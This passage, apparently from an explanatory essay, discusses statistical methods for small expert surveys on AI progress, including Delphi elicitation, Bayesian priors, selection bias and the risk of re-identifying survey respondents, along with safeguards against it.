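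Field and colleagues show every answer by plotting one dot for each participant, grouped by type of employer. Readers can see that the nonprofit group has only two people, whereas a statement that "50% of nonprofit researchers" held some view would hide the fact that this was one person. The plot also shows clusters and outliers that an average would hide.

In structured elicitation, researchers use a small panel to reach careful estimates instead of treating it as a small poll. In the Delphi method, experts answer privately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The private first round matters because people may defer to a senior colleague once discussion starts, and the later answers are no longer independent.

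Another method, developed by Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. It is hard to apply to AI timelines because few relevant forecasts have come due. Zhang and colleagues report that only two milestones from the 2016 survey had resolved by January 2022, while the forecasts implied 3.9 on average, with a 95% range from 1 to 7. That range includes almost any plausible result, so the comparison hardly tests the group's accuracy and can't identify its best forecasters.

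**Bayesian models** combine the data with a *prior*, a numerical expression of what the analyst believed beforehand. Suppose the prior is equivalent to ten imaginary interviews, with five yes answers and five no. If 20 of 25 real respondents say yes, adding the prior gives 25 out of 35, which lowers the estimate from 80% to 71%. With 800 yes answers out of 1,000, the same prior lowers it only to 79.7%. Because the prior has the most influence when the sample is small, the analyst should publish results for several reasonable priors.

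A model can also include assumptions about selection. If people who worry about automated AI research were twice as likely to agree to an interview, the 80% would correspond to 67% of the population, and if they were three times as likely, to 57%. An analyst could assign probabilities to these ratios and calculate a wider, more realistic interval. But the 25 interviews contain no information about the ratio, so those probabilities would come entirely from the analyst's judgment.

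A survey can describe the people it sampled without generalising to others. A count such as "20 of the 25 people interviewed" is accurate however the team found them. Field and colleagues mostly take this approach, calling their results descriptive and acknowledging that their sampling wasn't random. A small sample can also prove that a view exists. If one researcher at a leading company expects gradual progress, then not everyone there expects an explosion. Proving that a view is absent is much harder. If 10% of a population holds a view, even a random sample of 25 people has about a 7% chance of including nobody who holds it.

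### Identifying respondents

Publishing individual answers lets others check an analysis, but in a small profession it can reveal who gave them. Removing names isn't enough if the file still contains facts that anyone can look up. Someone trying to identify a participant could use the same public sources that Grace and colleagues used to compare respondents with non-respondents.

A few ordinary facts can narrow the search to one or two participants. Suppose that one in ten of the 2,778 participants are women, one in four work in industry, one in five studied in Europe and one in ten started a PhD in a given year. If these traits are unrelated, an average of only 1.4 participants will match all four. The list of possible participants is also public, because everyone invited had published at one of six known venues in 2022. The preprint thanks many participants by name, with their permission,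 which is harmless on its own but confirms that their answers are in the data.

The risk of identifying participants is greater in interview studies. Field and colleagues replaced names with numbers, generalised employers and let participants review their quotations, but their table of participants lists only one startup founder, one postdoctoral fellow and one forecasting researcher. The numbers also let readers collect everything one participant said, and people who recommended colleagues for an interview can guess who some of the other participants were. Plots of every answer can reveal opinions too. If both dots for a two-person group are in the same place, anyone who knows that a friend in that group took part knows the friend's opinion.

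A breach could harm participants who criticised their employer or admitted to views that their colleagues mock. It could also make later surveys less accurate, because people who doubt their anonymity may give safer answers or decline to take part.

A common safeguard is to release a file only if at least, say, five people share each combination of traits in it. The team can achieve this by replacing exact years with ten-year bands, merging small regions or leaving out some traits. Written comments need separate checks, since a participant may mention their own project. More detailed data can go to researchers who sign an agreement not to identify anyone.

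Each of these steps prevents outsiders from doing some analyses. For example, they can't estimate how similar colleagues' answers are without knowing who works or publishes with whom, and that information identifies people. The survey team can calculate this correlation itself before removing the identifying details, and then publish only the result.
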